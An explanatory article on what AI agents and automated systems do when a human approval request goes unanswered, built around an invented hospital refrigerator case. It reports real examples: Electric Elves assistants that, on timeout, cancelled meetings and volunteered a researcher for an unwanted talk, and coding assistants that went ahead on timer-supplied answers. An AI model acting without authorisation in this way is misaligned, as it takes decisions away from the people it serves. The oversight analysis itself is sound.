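# When an AI system's request to act goes unanswered: holding still or proceeding on timeout

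## What can happen when an AI asks to act and nobody answers

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks as well as producing text, such as sending messages, running commands and booking services. Organisations that run agents usually let them do some things without asking and require a person's permission for others. That person may be asleep, in a meeting or out of signal, so whoever runs the service has to decide beforehand what the agent will do if no answer comes, even if that is only to keep waiting. In the 1970s, long before language models, engineers working on undersea robots distinguished machines that act once a person approves from machines that act unless a person objects in time.

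In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy keeps £40,000 of medicines in a refrigerator, and an AI system monitors the temperature. One night an alarm indicates that the refrigerator has failed, and the system asks the on-call pharmacist to approve a £600 courier to move the stock to a working refrigerator elsewhere. If the refrigerator has failed, the courier must leave by minute 75 or the stock will spoil. Three in ten alarms are false, in which case the £600 would be wasted.

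The pharmacist in this invented hospital takes 30 minutes to reply on average, and the reply times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the silence has lasted. The probability of still having no answer after t minutes is e^(−t/30), which is 37% at 30 minutes, 14% at 60 minutes and 8% at 75 minutes, the last moment when a courier would be of any use.

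The monitor can also send a request to destroy stock that its readings mark as spoiled. Nobody can undo the destruction. Keeping the suspect stock locked away instead costs £200, and a pharmacist can examine it in the morning. Real vaccine stores follow a similar rule. In *Handling a Temperature Excursion in Your Vaccine Storage Unit*, the CDC, the US public health agency, tells staff to label exposed vaccines as not for use, move them to correct storage in a separate container, and not discard them.

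The same monitor sends both requests to the same pharmacist. But an unneeded courier wastes £600, while destroying good medicine wastes £40,000, so a rule that suits one request may be very bad for the other.

### Terms

The right-hand column applies each term to the invented refrigerator.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A message in which an AI system asks a person to allow, refuse or choose an action that the system has proposed | "Approve a courier for £600?" |
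| Time limit | How long the system waits for an answer before its default applies | Some number of minutes, at most 75 if the courier is to be of use |
| Default | What the system does when the time limit passes without an answer | Any of the courses below |
| Hold | The default under which the system does not take the proposed action and things stay as they are | The stock stays in the refrigerator |
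| Proceed on timeout | The default under which the system takes the proposed action although nobody approved it | The courier leaves without a yes |
| Interim action | A smaller, reversible step that reduces the harm of delay while the system still seeks a person | Reserving a van that the hospital can release again |
| Objection window | A period in which a person can stop an announced action that will otherwise happen | "Courier leaves in 20 minutes unless you reply STOP" |
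| Escalation | Passing an unanswered request to another person or channel | Paging a second pharmacist |
| Cost of waiting, W(t) | The harm that builds up while a decision is outstanding | Nothing before minute 75, then £40,000 if the failure is real |
| Reply rate, h(t) | The chance per minute that a person who has not yet answered will answer now | 1/30, or about 3.3%, at every minute |
| Timeout handler | The code that runs when the time limit passes | The lines that send the courier, or do not |

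### Permission, question or notice

Agent software often sends three quite different messages through one mechanism, with one timer attached.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents inside companies. It reserves approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. The action goes ahead only if someone approves it, and a rejection cancels it. If nobody answers in time, the system either cancels the action or keeps it on hold, depending on how the organisation has configured it.

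A clarifying question may leave nothing to approve. Suppose the invented monitor asks which of two other sites should receive the stock. Silence cannot mean yes, because yes does not answer the question. To go on, the system would have to pick a site itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation mathematically. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and can deal with at most one pending question. Meanwhile, the agent can search for the answer, do the parts of the task that do not depend on it, or wait. A task counts as complete only when that independent work is finished and the open requirement is resolved, so the passing of time alone never settles a question.

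The remaining kind is a notice that the action will happen unless somebody stops it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) compares the notice with the permission request in a military setting, where an automated system classifies something as a target. With a human "in the loop", the engagement goes ahead only if the operator authorises it, while with a human "on the loop", it goes ahead as long as the operator stays passive. On this account, the only difference is whether the operator must actively respond for the chosen action to happen. That difference is small if the operator is at the desk and has made up their mind, as the model assumes, but if the operator has left the room, it determines whether the engagement goes ahead.

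A message can look like one kind and work like another. Agno's *Timeout*, a documentation page for a toolkit with which developers build agents, has an example in which an agent drafts an email and a person reviews it. The developer sets a limit of 300 seconds and the policy "approve", and the reviewer sees a note that the draft auto-approves in five minutes. The step is called a review, but the reviewer has an objection window. Take away the note and the reviewer would have no way of knowing. (Agno also has no background timer. The policy takes effect only when some other code next resumes the workflow, so "five minutes" is the earliest moment of approval and not the actual one.)

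Some designs distinguish between kinds of request. Agno's timeout policies do not apply to steps that ask the user for input. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific work that lets the user choose how much the agent may do alone, up to a tier that authorises every class of risk. Even in that tier, the system never auto-approves a permission request or a high-risk confirmation.

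### What the system can do when time runs out

Suppose the invented hospital sets a 60-minute time limit for the courier request. It can choose from five defaults for what happens if nobody answers in time.

| Default | What the monitor does at minute 60 | If the refrigerator has failed | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Leaves the request open and sends nobody | Stock survives only if the pharmacist approves by minute 75 | No cost, unless the pharmacist approves anyway |
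| Cancel the task | Closes the request | £40,000 lost | No cost |
| Interim action | Reserves a van and keeps paging | As for hold, but a yes at minute 74 still gets a van out in time | Any reservation fee |
| Escalate | Pages a second pharmacist | Stock survives if either pharmacist approves by minute 75 | £600 if either approves |
| Proceed on timeout | Sends the courier | Stock survives, for £600 | £600 wasted |

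Holding and cancelling both leave the stock where it is at minute 60, but the pharmacist can still answer a held request. With the invented reply times, a pharmacist who has been silent for an hour has a 39% chance of answering in the next 15 minutes. If the request has been cancelled, that answer comes too late. Agno can also skip the step and continue with the rest of the workflow. In the courier example, skipping would be worse than holding if a later step depended on the stock having been moved, such as switching the refrigerator off for repair.

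Holding can also last indefinitely. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, catalogues the decisions built into agent harnesses, the programs that turn a language model's replies into actions. Joshi lists three ways to wait for an answer to an approval request: deny after a timeout, wait without limit, or wait without limit and send one reminder. Proceeding is not on the list, and Joshi's own rule is that a running harness never answers an approval request automatically. Four of the five harnesses compared on this point wait without limit. The sample is small and was tested by the developer of another harness, so it gives little idea of how common the practice is, but it does show that some builders ship harnesses that work this way. When nobody is present from the start, as in a scheduled overnight job, Joshi recommends that the harness immediately refuse anything that needs a person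 and report that nobody is present.

An agent can keep working while one of its actions is on hold. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the details of the blocked action and gives the agent a reference number for the pending approval. The agent can then take up other tasks, tell the user what is pending, or plan alternatives. The invented monitor could keep watching the pharmacy's other refrigerators while the courier request stays open. Holding is therefore less disruptive than it first looks, though it doesn't protect the medicines in the broken refrigerator.

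Researchers were already studying interim actions by 2002. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. Earlier methods made the assistant either hand the decision to the user and wait, or decide alone. Either choice could fail badly, because the user might be unreachable while colleagues waited in a meeting room, or the assistant might decide wrongly. When the group applied a rigid choice of this kind in their own office, they reported that it "failed dramatically". They added a third kind of step, an interim action that changes the arrangements around the decision. For example, telling everyone that the meeting will start late causes some inconvenience but gives more time to reach a better answer. The assistant then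 follows a planned sequence, such as trying to decide, delaying the meeting, and only then asking the user.

Neither interim action nor escalation settles what the system should do if nobody ever answers. The van cannot wait at the door all night, the second pharmacist may also be asleep, and at minute 75 the monitor must either send the courier or not. A policy that ends with "escalate" still has a default for when the escalation goes unanswered, and if nobody specified that default, it will be whatever the code does.

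### No answer, a late answer, a partial answer

A timeout handler can detect only that no valid answer has arrived. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the user ever read it. Some software can distinguish silence from a dismissal. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between agents and the programs through which people use them, has three responses: "accept", "decline" for an explicit no, and "cancel" when the person closes the request without choosing. A cancelled request probably reached somebody's screen, while an unanswered one may not have. But Joshi describes a harness that records "cancel" when it shuts down with a request open, then treats that entry as a refusal by the user when it restarts.

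Late answers do harm when the software applies them to a situation that has changed. If the invented pharmacist approves at minute 80, the courier fee is spent on moving spoiled medicine. If the monitor had already proceeded, a "no" at minute 80 comes after the van has left. Joshi's remedy covers the case where someone stops the agent. The stop withdraws every open request, and the harness rejects any later answer and tells the model that nobody refused. *Agent-First Tool API* instead resumes the saved action exactly as it was, so that its details cannot change while it waits. Those details do not include the refrigerator's current temperature, so an approval that arrives hours later requires a new check of the facts before the action runs.

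Some replies are neither yes nor no. "On it, give me ten minutes" shows that the pharmacist is awake but authorises nothing. "Move the insulin, leave the rest" authorises part of the action. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether the first reply stops the timeout, and whether the second leaves a new request open for the remaining stock. A bare "ok" is more dangerous when the courier request and the destruction request are both waiting. Joshi warns against software that holds only one current request, because an answer can be applied to a request the person never saw, and prefers a separate identifier for each. *Research-Native by Construction* goes further and derives the identifier from the decision, its kind and the choices on offer. If the choices change, so does the identifier, and the system rejects an answer to the old set. In the invented pharmacy, that check could prevent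 an "ok" meant for a £600 courier from authorising the destruction of £40,000 of stock.

### Approval and veto since 1978

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms for a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is remembered mostly for a ten-step scale of automation, which is restated in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard. The scale runs from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. On the fifth step, the system executes an action "upon user approval". On the sixth, it first gives the user "a limited time to veto". These steps feel much alike to an attentive user, but if the user doesn't answer, the system acts only on the sixth.

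Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and wasn't meant as design advice. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other, and quotes Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people took the levels. The scale has a more specific problem for unanswered requests, which is that each step describes who acts but not what harm acting or waiting would do. The FAA chapter adds a rule that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting an action. That rule fits the destruction request well, but in the courier case, where three in ten alarms are false, it could leave a sound suggestion on a sleeping pharmacist's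 phone while the stock warms up.

Neither holding nor proceeding is neutral. Holding can leave the decision with the person, since, as Joshi notes, waiting without a limit "never answers for the person", whereas a denial after a timeout does. But if the refrigerator has failed and the monitor holds past minute 75, the stock is lost, just as if the pharmacist had said no. If the monitor proceeds, it spends the hospital's money in response to an alarm that nobody checked. Some coding assistants in 2026 similarly went ahead on answers that a timer had supplied.

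Whether a system waits or proceeds when nobody answers, somebody chose that default. *Plan or not* (2014) reports an experiment on remotely controlled search-and-rescue robots in which the designers built a version with each default. Each time the robot finished an action, the interface beeped and gave the human partner ten seconds to respond. If the partner didn't respond, one version sent the robot on to the next action in its plan, and the other kept it waiting.

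In commercial software, the choice is often less visible because it is a default setting. A developer who uses Agno and sets no time limit gets a workflow that waits indefinitely. One who sets only a time limit gets a workflow that cancels when the limit expires. Agno's guidance recommends "approve" where the action is low-risk and delay is costly, and "cancel" where the step is critical and proceeding without review is unacceptable. A hurried developer could easily label a refrigerator full of medicines "critical" and choose "cancel", although the unreviewed action is sending a £600 van. Whether to send the van depends on the expected cost of each option, which the label "critical" doesn't measure. With a 75-minute limit, the developer's setting would decide about one courier request in twelve, whether the alarm was true or false.

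## Checking whether holding still is safe

Before choosing a default, whoever runs the system has to describe, minute by minute, what will happen if the system does nothing. With the invented refrigerator, holding still costs nothing until minute 75 and may then cost £40,000 at once.

Harm can also follow other timelines. A leaking pipe does more damage every minute, while a misspelt name on an unpublished web page does none until someone publishes it. Setting a sensible default requires knowing which kind of timeline applies.

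### What stays the same when a system holds

Leaving an action undone does not always preserve the status quo, because "status quo" can mean three things: the present state, which is how things are now; the present course, which is where they are heading if nobody intervenes; or the present treatment, which is whatever a person or machine is doing to keep them as they are. All three are the same for a box on a shelf.

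Holding still can mean different things when software is steering a moving car. Suppose the car is on a motorway at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second. To preserve the car's present position, the software would have to brake to a halt. If it literally did nothing and left the controls where they were, the car would leave its lane at the next bend and crash, because staying in the lane requires constant small corrections.

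Suppose a pump is giving a patient in intensive care a drug that keeps up blood pressure. It delivers 5 ml an hour and 4 ml remain. An AI system asks a nurse to approve a switch to a second syringe, which is already loaded. The patient's blood pressure is normal and will probably stay normal for 48 minutes, until the first syringe runs out, and then it will fall. Somebody has to change what the pump is doing to keep the patient stable. Leaving the pump alone would also harm a patient who is receiving an opioid and whose breathing is slowing, but in that case somebody has to stop the pump.

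A pending payment shows how much can depend on the wording of the request. Suppose a company's payment of £20,000 to a supplier will leave the bank at 17:00, and a fraud-checking system has doubts about it. If the system asks the treasurer "May I block this payment?", gets no answer and holds, the money leaves. If it asks "May I release this payment?" and holds, the money stays. The account and the suspicion are the same in both versions. Since a fraudulent payment can be very hard to recover and a late one can usually go out the next morning, the cautious result is to keep the money in the account, although under the first wording the system can achieve that only by proceeding on timeout. (Even this has a cost, because a supplier who ships goods on credit may stop if the company pays late.)

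A policy is therefore safer if it states the condition the organisation wants, such as "the money stays in the account until 09:00", than if it only uses the word "hold".

### Vehicles whose operators do not respond

Vehicle regulators and manufacturers have had to specify such conditions in detail, because a vehicle keeps moving when its operator stops responding.

The main text for cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from UNECE, the United Nations body that issues shared vehicle rules. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver does something else. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes and on the minimal-risk manoeuvre,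 which is what the car does when the driver does not take over.

When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take back control. UNECE explains in an earlier amendment that the car must also then suspend any on-board display the driver was using for something other than driving. The system keeps driving while it waits. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins the minimal-risk manoeuvre and slows to a standstill, though it may begin at once if there is a severe fault. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The driver can end the manoeuvre at any point by taking over. A car stopped on a motorway is still in danger from the traffic behind it, which is presumably why the manoeuvre is called minimal-risk rather than safe.

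An aeroplane in flight cannot stop and wait. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aeroplanes, flies to an airport and lands without a pilot's help. According to *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025), from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Garmin designed it to take control automatically if the pilot becomes unresponsive, for example through lack of oxygen.

Garmin's Autoland system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to the company's account in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers landed itself at an airport near Denver. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system activated by itself after the plane lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Both pilots were conscious. Heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously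 in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. Flying attributes that decision to the complex flying conditions.

For these pilots, Autoland worked like an action with an objection window. The flight is good evidence that the system can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but it did not test what happens when a pilot cannot respond. One flight is also little evidence of how often the system might take over needlessly, since more than 1,700 aircraft carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

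A vigilance device on a train requires the driver to perform a small action at intervals and stops the train if the driver doesn't. On many German trains, the driver has to release a pedal briefly at least every 30 seconds. If that doesn't happen, a lamp lights, a buzzer sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the brakes come on after another 2.5 seconds. Stopping is a good default on a railway because the signals keep other trains out of an occupied stretch of track. However, a burning train in a tunnel should usually get out before it stops.

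In all of these cases, the machine has to do something difficult to reach the safer condition, such as steering while it slows down. The same is true of some software. If an AI agent pauses halfway through moving a customer database to a new server, the records may be split between the old server and the new one. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the agent should finish the batch, undo it or stop where it is.

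### Prescriptions that lapse unless somebody renews them

Hospitals have long used automatic stop orders, a default that looks cautious but can still do harm. Under such an order, a prescription ends after a fixed time unless a clinician renews it. The rule is meant for drugs ordered without an end date, which might otherwise continue only because nobody thought to stop them. Polk Medical Center's *Automatic Stop Order* (2014), a policy from one US hospital, sets the limit at 72 hours for antibiotics, five days for most opioid painkillers, and 48 hours for the opioid meperidine.

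*Automatic Stop Orders*, a guide from Public Health Ontario, says these orders reduce drug costs and prompt doctors to reconsider a treatment. It also warns that treatment can stop too early, often because somebody missed the notification.

*Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (2020) gives some idea of how often this happens. A hospital had pharmacists review antimicrobial prescriptions that were about to expire, and taught prescribers to use a long-term order for drugs taken to prevent infection. Over 13 months the pharmacists intervened 401 times, and in 295 of those cases, about three in four, the drug was ordered again. For co-trimoxazole, one of the preventive drugs, the share of doses presumed missed fell from 8.4% to 6.2%.

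The pharmacists may have stepped in mainly where a lapse looked like a mistake, so the share of all lapses that were wrong may be lower than three-quarters. The study compared the periods before and after the change without a separate control group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But the figures show that patients were losing treatment their doctors wanted them to have. About one dose in sixteen was still missed after the hospital tried to prevent this, though some of those doses may have been missed for reasons unrelated to stop orders.

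The benefit is not guaranteed either. ContagionLive's *Mandatory Stop Dates, Indication Documentation Do Not Impact Length of Antibiotic Therapy* reports on a hospital that introduced default stop dates and required prescribers to record the reason for each antibiotic. Among patients with bacterial pneumonia, the median course lasted 4.4 days before the change and 4.5 days after. Readmissions and deaths did not differ, but the later group had only 82 patients, so the study could easily have missed a rare harm.

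Public Health Ontario also describes the opposite failure, in which the course runs too long. A doctor who doesn't know the patient may renew the order without considering whether the patient still needs the drug. Switching a patient from an intravenous drug to tablets can also restart the count of treatment days.

A stop order is a problem because it treats continuing a drug as the action that needs approval, when for the patient the change is stopping it. AI systems can face the same problem whenever something is due to expire. Suppose an agent asks for permission to renew the security certificate of a company's website. If nobody answers and the agent waits, the certificate expires and browsers start warning visitors away, even though a log would show that the agent had taken no action.

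### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

So far, the examples have been cases in which doing nothing causes harm. Weapons provide the best-known rule in the other direction.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, included a rule on lost connections for semi-autonomous weapons on board or integrated with unmanned platforms such as drones. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a human operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. Silence therefore did not count as permission to attack a new target, but the weapon could still attack one the operator had chosen before the connection failed.

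People still quote that sentence, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive, omits it. Part of the sentence's effect survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is still limited to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits, the new text also requires it to end the attack or get more input from the operator. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, takes this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits of time and place.

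Neither version is a general ban on acting without an answer. The directive defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive has never required a human in the loop.

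The policy may be about to change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due in early September. The briefing suggests that the order could herald a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. No new version appears to have been published by early December. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, US targeting doctrine revised in April envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. That would shift people's role from approving actions towards vetoing them, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human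 is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Whatever the next version contains, there are good reasons for a weapon to hold when its operator goes silent. If it holds, the operator may still order the attack once the connection is restored, but a killing can't be undone. The people in danger also had no part in choosing the system and can't object to it, whereas the hospital in the courier example would bear either loss, the wasted £600 or the lost stock. An enemy can also cause the silence. If losing the connection let a weapon choose its own targets, anyone able to jam the signal could trigger that, possibly while feeding false data to its sensors.

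Waiting can also kill people. For this reason, the 2023 directive exempts from senior review weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as incoming missiles, not at people. Its definition of failure also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". So an action's irreversibility isn't enough to decide whether the system should wait. The case for holding still is strongest when acting would irreversibly harm people who would otherwise be unhurt and waiting would mainly mean that the operator misses an opportunity, and much weaker when a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds.

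### When an interim action is good enough

An interim action can avoid the choice between these risks, but only if the person can still say yes or no when they see the request. The action must also reduce the harm of delay or provide more time. Reserving a van for the invented pharmacy provides only a few minutes.

An interim action that postponed the deadline would help much more. Suppose the monitor could switch on a backup cooling unit in the refrigerator that protected the stock for another two hours. With the invented reply times, the probability of still having no answer would fall from 8% at minute 75 to about 0.15% at minute 195. This assumes that the pharmacist doesn't become less likely to answer as time passes, which would be wrong if their phone were broken.

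Nobody approves the interim action at the time either, so somebody has to authorise it in advance and limit the harm it may do. It also needs a time limit. A software assistant that kept postponing the same meeting would in effect have cancelled it, and if the pharmacy locks suspect medicines away and forgets them until they expire, it has in effect destroyed them.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 Pentagon memorandum on approving equipment that defends against drones. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. If an official leaves a request unanswered for 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office rather than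 treat the silence as approval.

### Five questions to ask about a request

The table lists answers to the same questions for both requests from the invented refrigerator monitor. When the facts are uncertain, as with an alarm that may be false, the answers should describe the worst reasonably likely case.

| Question | Send the courier | Destroy the suspect stock |
|---|---|---|
| Is the present course stable? | No, if the refrigerator has failed | Yes, once the stock is locked away |
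| For how long? | 75 minutes | At least until a pharmacist examines it in the morning |
| Who bears the harm of delay? | The hospital, and any patients who need the medicines | The hospital, which pays £200 to keep the stock |
| Can anyone undo the action? | The stock can come back, but the £600 is gone | No |
| Is there an interim action? | Reserving a van, which does not move the deadline | Locking the stock away |

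If the present course will stay stable for longer than it takes to reach somebody, the system should hold. If it won't, the system should look for an interim action that makes it stable for long enough. The system should seriously consider proceeding on timeout only if there is no such action, and then it should choose an action that people can reverse or whose consequences they have agreed to accept. If the action could do irreversible harm to other people, the system should still hold, unless waiting would very probably do them or others comparable harm.

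The destruction request is easy to settle on this test. The monitor should keep the stock locked away and wait as long as it takes to get an answer. Locking it away is essential, because a nurse might take a spoiled dose during the night if the stock were still on the shelf.

The courier request is harder. The monitor can wait for the pharmacist at first, but by minute 75 holding may no longer be right. The choice then depends on how likely the alarm is to be false and how much harm each mistake would do.

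## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of a wrong action

The University of Southern California research group whose office assistants appeared earlier developed one way to weigh these two mistakes against each other. It did so after its assistants had first waited too long for answers and then acted too soon.

### Electric Elves

The group named its project Electric Elves. Each member had a software assistant, which reached its user through a dialog box on a workstation, a mobile phone or a handheld computer. The assistant most often had to decide whether to tell colleagues that its user would be on time for a meeting. The user could usually judge this better than the software, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

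The first version learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should decide such cases alone in future. From the answers it built one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When the rules required it to ask, it waited for a reply without a time limit. Scerri and colleagues report that people wasted time at the meeting room because the absent user's assistant was still waiting for a reply.

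The group then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted on its own judgement. Performance improved, but the assistants made some serious mistakes once they were running day and night. One timeout forced a choice, and the assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another led an assistant to volunteer Tambe, one of the researchers, for a talk he was unwilling to give. Two further mistakes came from badly learned rules. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, and another postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

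A five-minute limit was reasonable for some requests and far too short for others. The group later estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If reply times followed an exponential distribution, the limit would expire before 37% of workstation replies, 92% of handheld replies and more than 99% of replies about talks arrived.

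The paper doesn't report how many requests the five-minute version handled well, so these cases show what can happen under a fixed limit, but not how often. The project's usage figures describe the system that replaced it. Ten people used that system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. *Electric Elves*, a retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), reports that almost a dozen assistants ran continuously for seven months.

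The replacement estimated the cost of each option before choosing one, and its developers report that it never repeated the earlier mistakes. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own system and had no comparison group. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

### The value of waiting until a given moment

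Scerri and colleagues write each plan as a string of letters. H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. H alone means the agent waits indefinitely for the human, and A alone means it acts without asking. D stands for an interim action such as postponing a meeting, so HDHA means the agent asks, buys time, asks again and finally acts.

The model compares plans using four inputs. The first is the quality of each party's decision, Q_H for the human and Q_A for the agent, which combines the chance of a mistake with the harm it would do. The second is the distribution of reply times, p(t), and the third is the cost of waiting, W(t). The fourth is what an interim action costs and how many minutes it gains. If the action gains 15 minutes, for example, the next few minutes of delay cost only what they would have cost 15 minutes earlier.

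Suppose the system asks, waits until time T, and then acts if nobody has answered. Writing S(T) for the probability of no reply by then, the expected value of this plan is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) (Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(T) (Q_A − W(T))

The integral covers every moment the person might answer, and counts the value of their decision minus the cost of the delay up to that moment. The last term covers the case in which nobody answers and the agent relies on its own decision.

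A footnote in the paper suggests differentiating to find the best time. The rule that follows is derived here, for the case where Q_H and Q_A stay constant. The terms containing W(T) cancel, leaving

V′(T) = p(T) (Q_H − Q_A) − S(T) W′(T)

Dividing by S(T) turns p(T) into the reply rate, h(T), so waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

h(T) (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(T)

The left side is the chance that the answer comes in the next minute, multiplied by how much better the person's decision would be. The right side is the loss from waiting that minute.

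The agent's own decision may also improve while it waits, in which case the rate of improvement belongs on the left side. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent withdraws its question if it finds the answer in its records, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

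The waiting rule is unreliable near a deadline because it only accounts for the next moment. At minute 74 of the invented refrigerator alarm, the rule favours waiting because there is a small chance of a useful reply and waiting does no harm at that moment, even though the courier will be useless one minute later.

The rule can also stop waiting too early. Suppose a building manager is on a flight that lands at 03:00, and a leak is doing £1 of damage a minute. At 02:50 the reply rate is zero, so the rule favours acting at once, even if waiting ten more minutes would cost only £10 and make a much better decision possible. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) finds a similar weakness in a short-sighted rule for when a small language model should hand its work to a stronger one, which does not account for the chance that one more step will produce useful evidence. If there is a deadline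 or the reply rate is about to change, the operator has to calculate V(T) for every possible time limit, including zero and infinity.

### When a timer adds nothing

If the reply rate is constant and each minute of delay does the same harm, waiting for a set time and then acting is never better than both acting at once and waiting indefinitely for a reply.

Suppose a pending decision costs £10 a minute and the person takes 30 minutes to reply on average. If reply times are exponentially distributed, someone who has been silent for an hour will still take another 30 minutes on average. The expected cost of further waiting is therefore £300, however long the system has already waited. The system should ask and keep waiting if the person's decision is worth over £300 more than its own, and otherwise should not wait at all.

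The table gives the expected cost of three policies, compared with an instant answer from the person.

| Extra value of the person's decision | Act at once | Wait 30 minutes, then act | Wait without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £500 | £374 | £300 |
| £200 | £200 | £263 | £300 |

The 30-minute limit comes second in both rows. With this limit, the system misses some valuable replies in the first case, and in the second it waits when waiting costs more money than it is worth.

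This follows from the paper's first lemma, a general result that an agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of continuing to wait exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over the agent's own. With a constant reply rate and a cost that doesn't accelerate, if waiting is worthwhile at the start, it stays worthwhile. The money already lost doesn't matter, since acting now can't recover it.

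A timer becomes useful when delay grows more expensive or a reply grows less likely. Suppose the cost per minute of waiting starts at zero and rises by 50p every minute, while the person's decision is worth £500 more than the system's own. If the chance of a reply in any minute is 1 in 30, another minute of waiting is worth £500/30, or about £16.70. The cost per minute reaches that amount after about 33 minutes, so the system should act then. A long silence can also make acting better than waiting, because it lowers the estimated chance of a reply.

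The group also tested the model on randomly generated cases with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers and a cost of waiting that rose exponentially. When the cost rose very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it with them. When it rose fast, the best plan was usually to give them a brief chance to respond and then act. In 70% of cases, the best plan involved transferring the decision more than once.

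A fixed timer can be adequate when the requests are all alike. The five-minute limit had failed because it treated a low-stakes postponement and an embarrassing cancellation the same way. The group's assistants also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, where the harm from delay and the pattern of bids changed little from week to week. For these, the researchers replaced their general planning program with three lines of code that waited and then chose. In three past auctions, the two versions closed at similar times.

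### The courier

For the invented courier request, assume that seven alarms in ten are real and that the pharmacist can tell a real failure from a false alarm. If the pharmacist answers in time, the hospital spends £600 only when the alarm is real, an average of £420 per alarm. If nobody answers by minute 75, sending the courier costs £600, while holding has a 70% chance of losing £40,000, an average loss of £28,000.

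| Policy | Average cost if the pharmacist answers in time (92%) | Average cost if not (8%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the courier at once | Not applicable | Not applicable | £600 |
| Ask, then proceed at minute 75 | £420 | £600 | £435 |
| Ask and hold | £420 | £28,000 | £2,684 |

Asking first saves £165 on average. Proceeding at the end saves another £2,249 compared with holding, even though the hospital reaches that point only one time in twelve. An earlier limit would cost slightly more, about £444 at 60 minutes and £486 at 30 minutes.

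Proceeding is cheaper than holding however quickly the pharmacist tends to reply, but it saves more when replies are slow. If the pharmacist took two hours to reply on average, proceeding at minute 75 would cost £516 and holding about £15,200. If the average were 15 minutes, the figures would be £421 and £606. Proceeding would also be cheaper with a much higher false-alarm rate, as long as the chance of a real failure, once nobody has answered by minute 75, is above 1.5%.

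The case for asking is less secure. The hospital would do better to send the courier without asking if the pharmacist wrongly refused it in more than about one in 150 real failures. A sleepy pharmacist who has already dealt with several false alarms might well make that mistake. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* also counts the interruption and the time spent answering as separate costs, and both apply here. If the hospital values a pharmacist's undisturbed night at more than £165, the monitor shouldn't ask.

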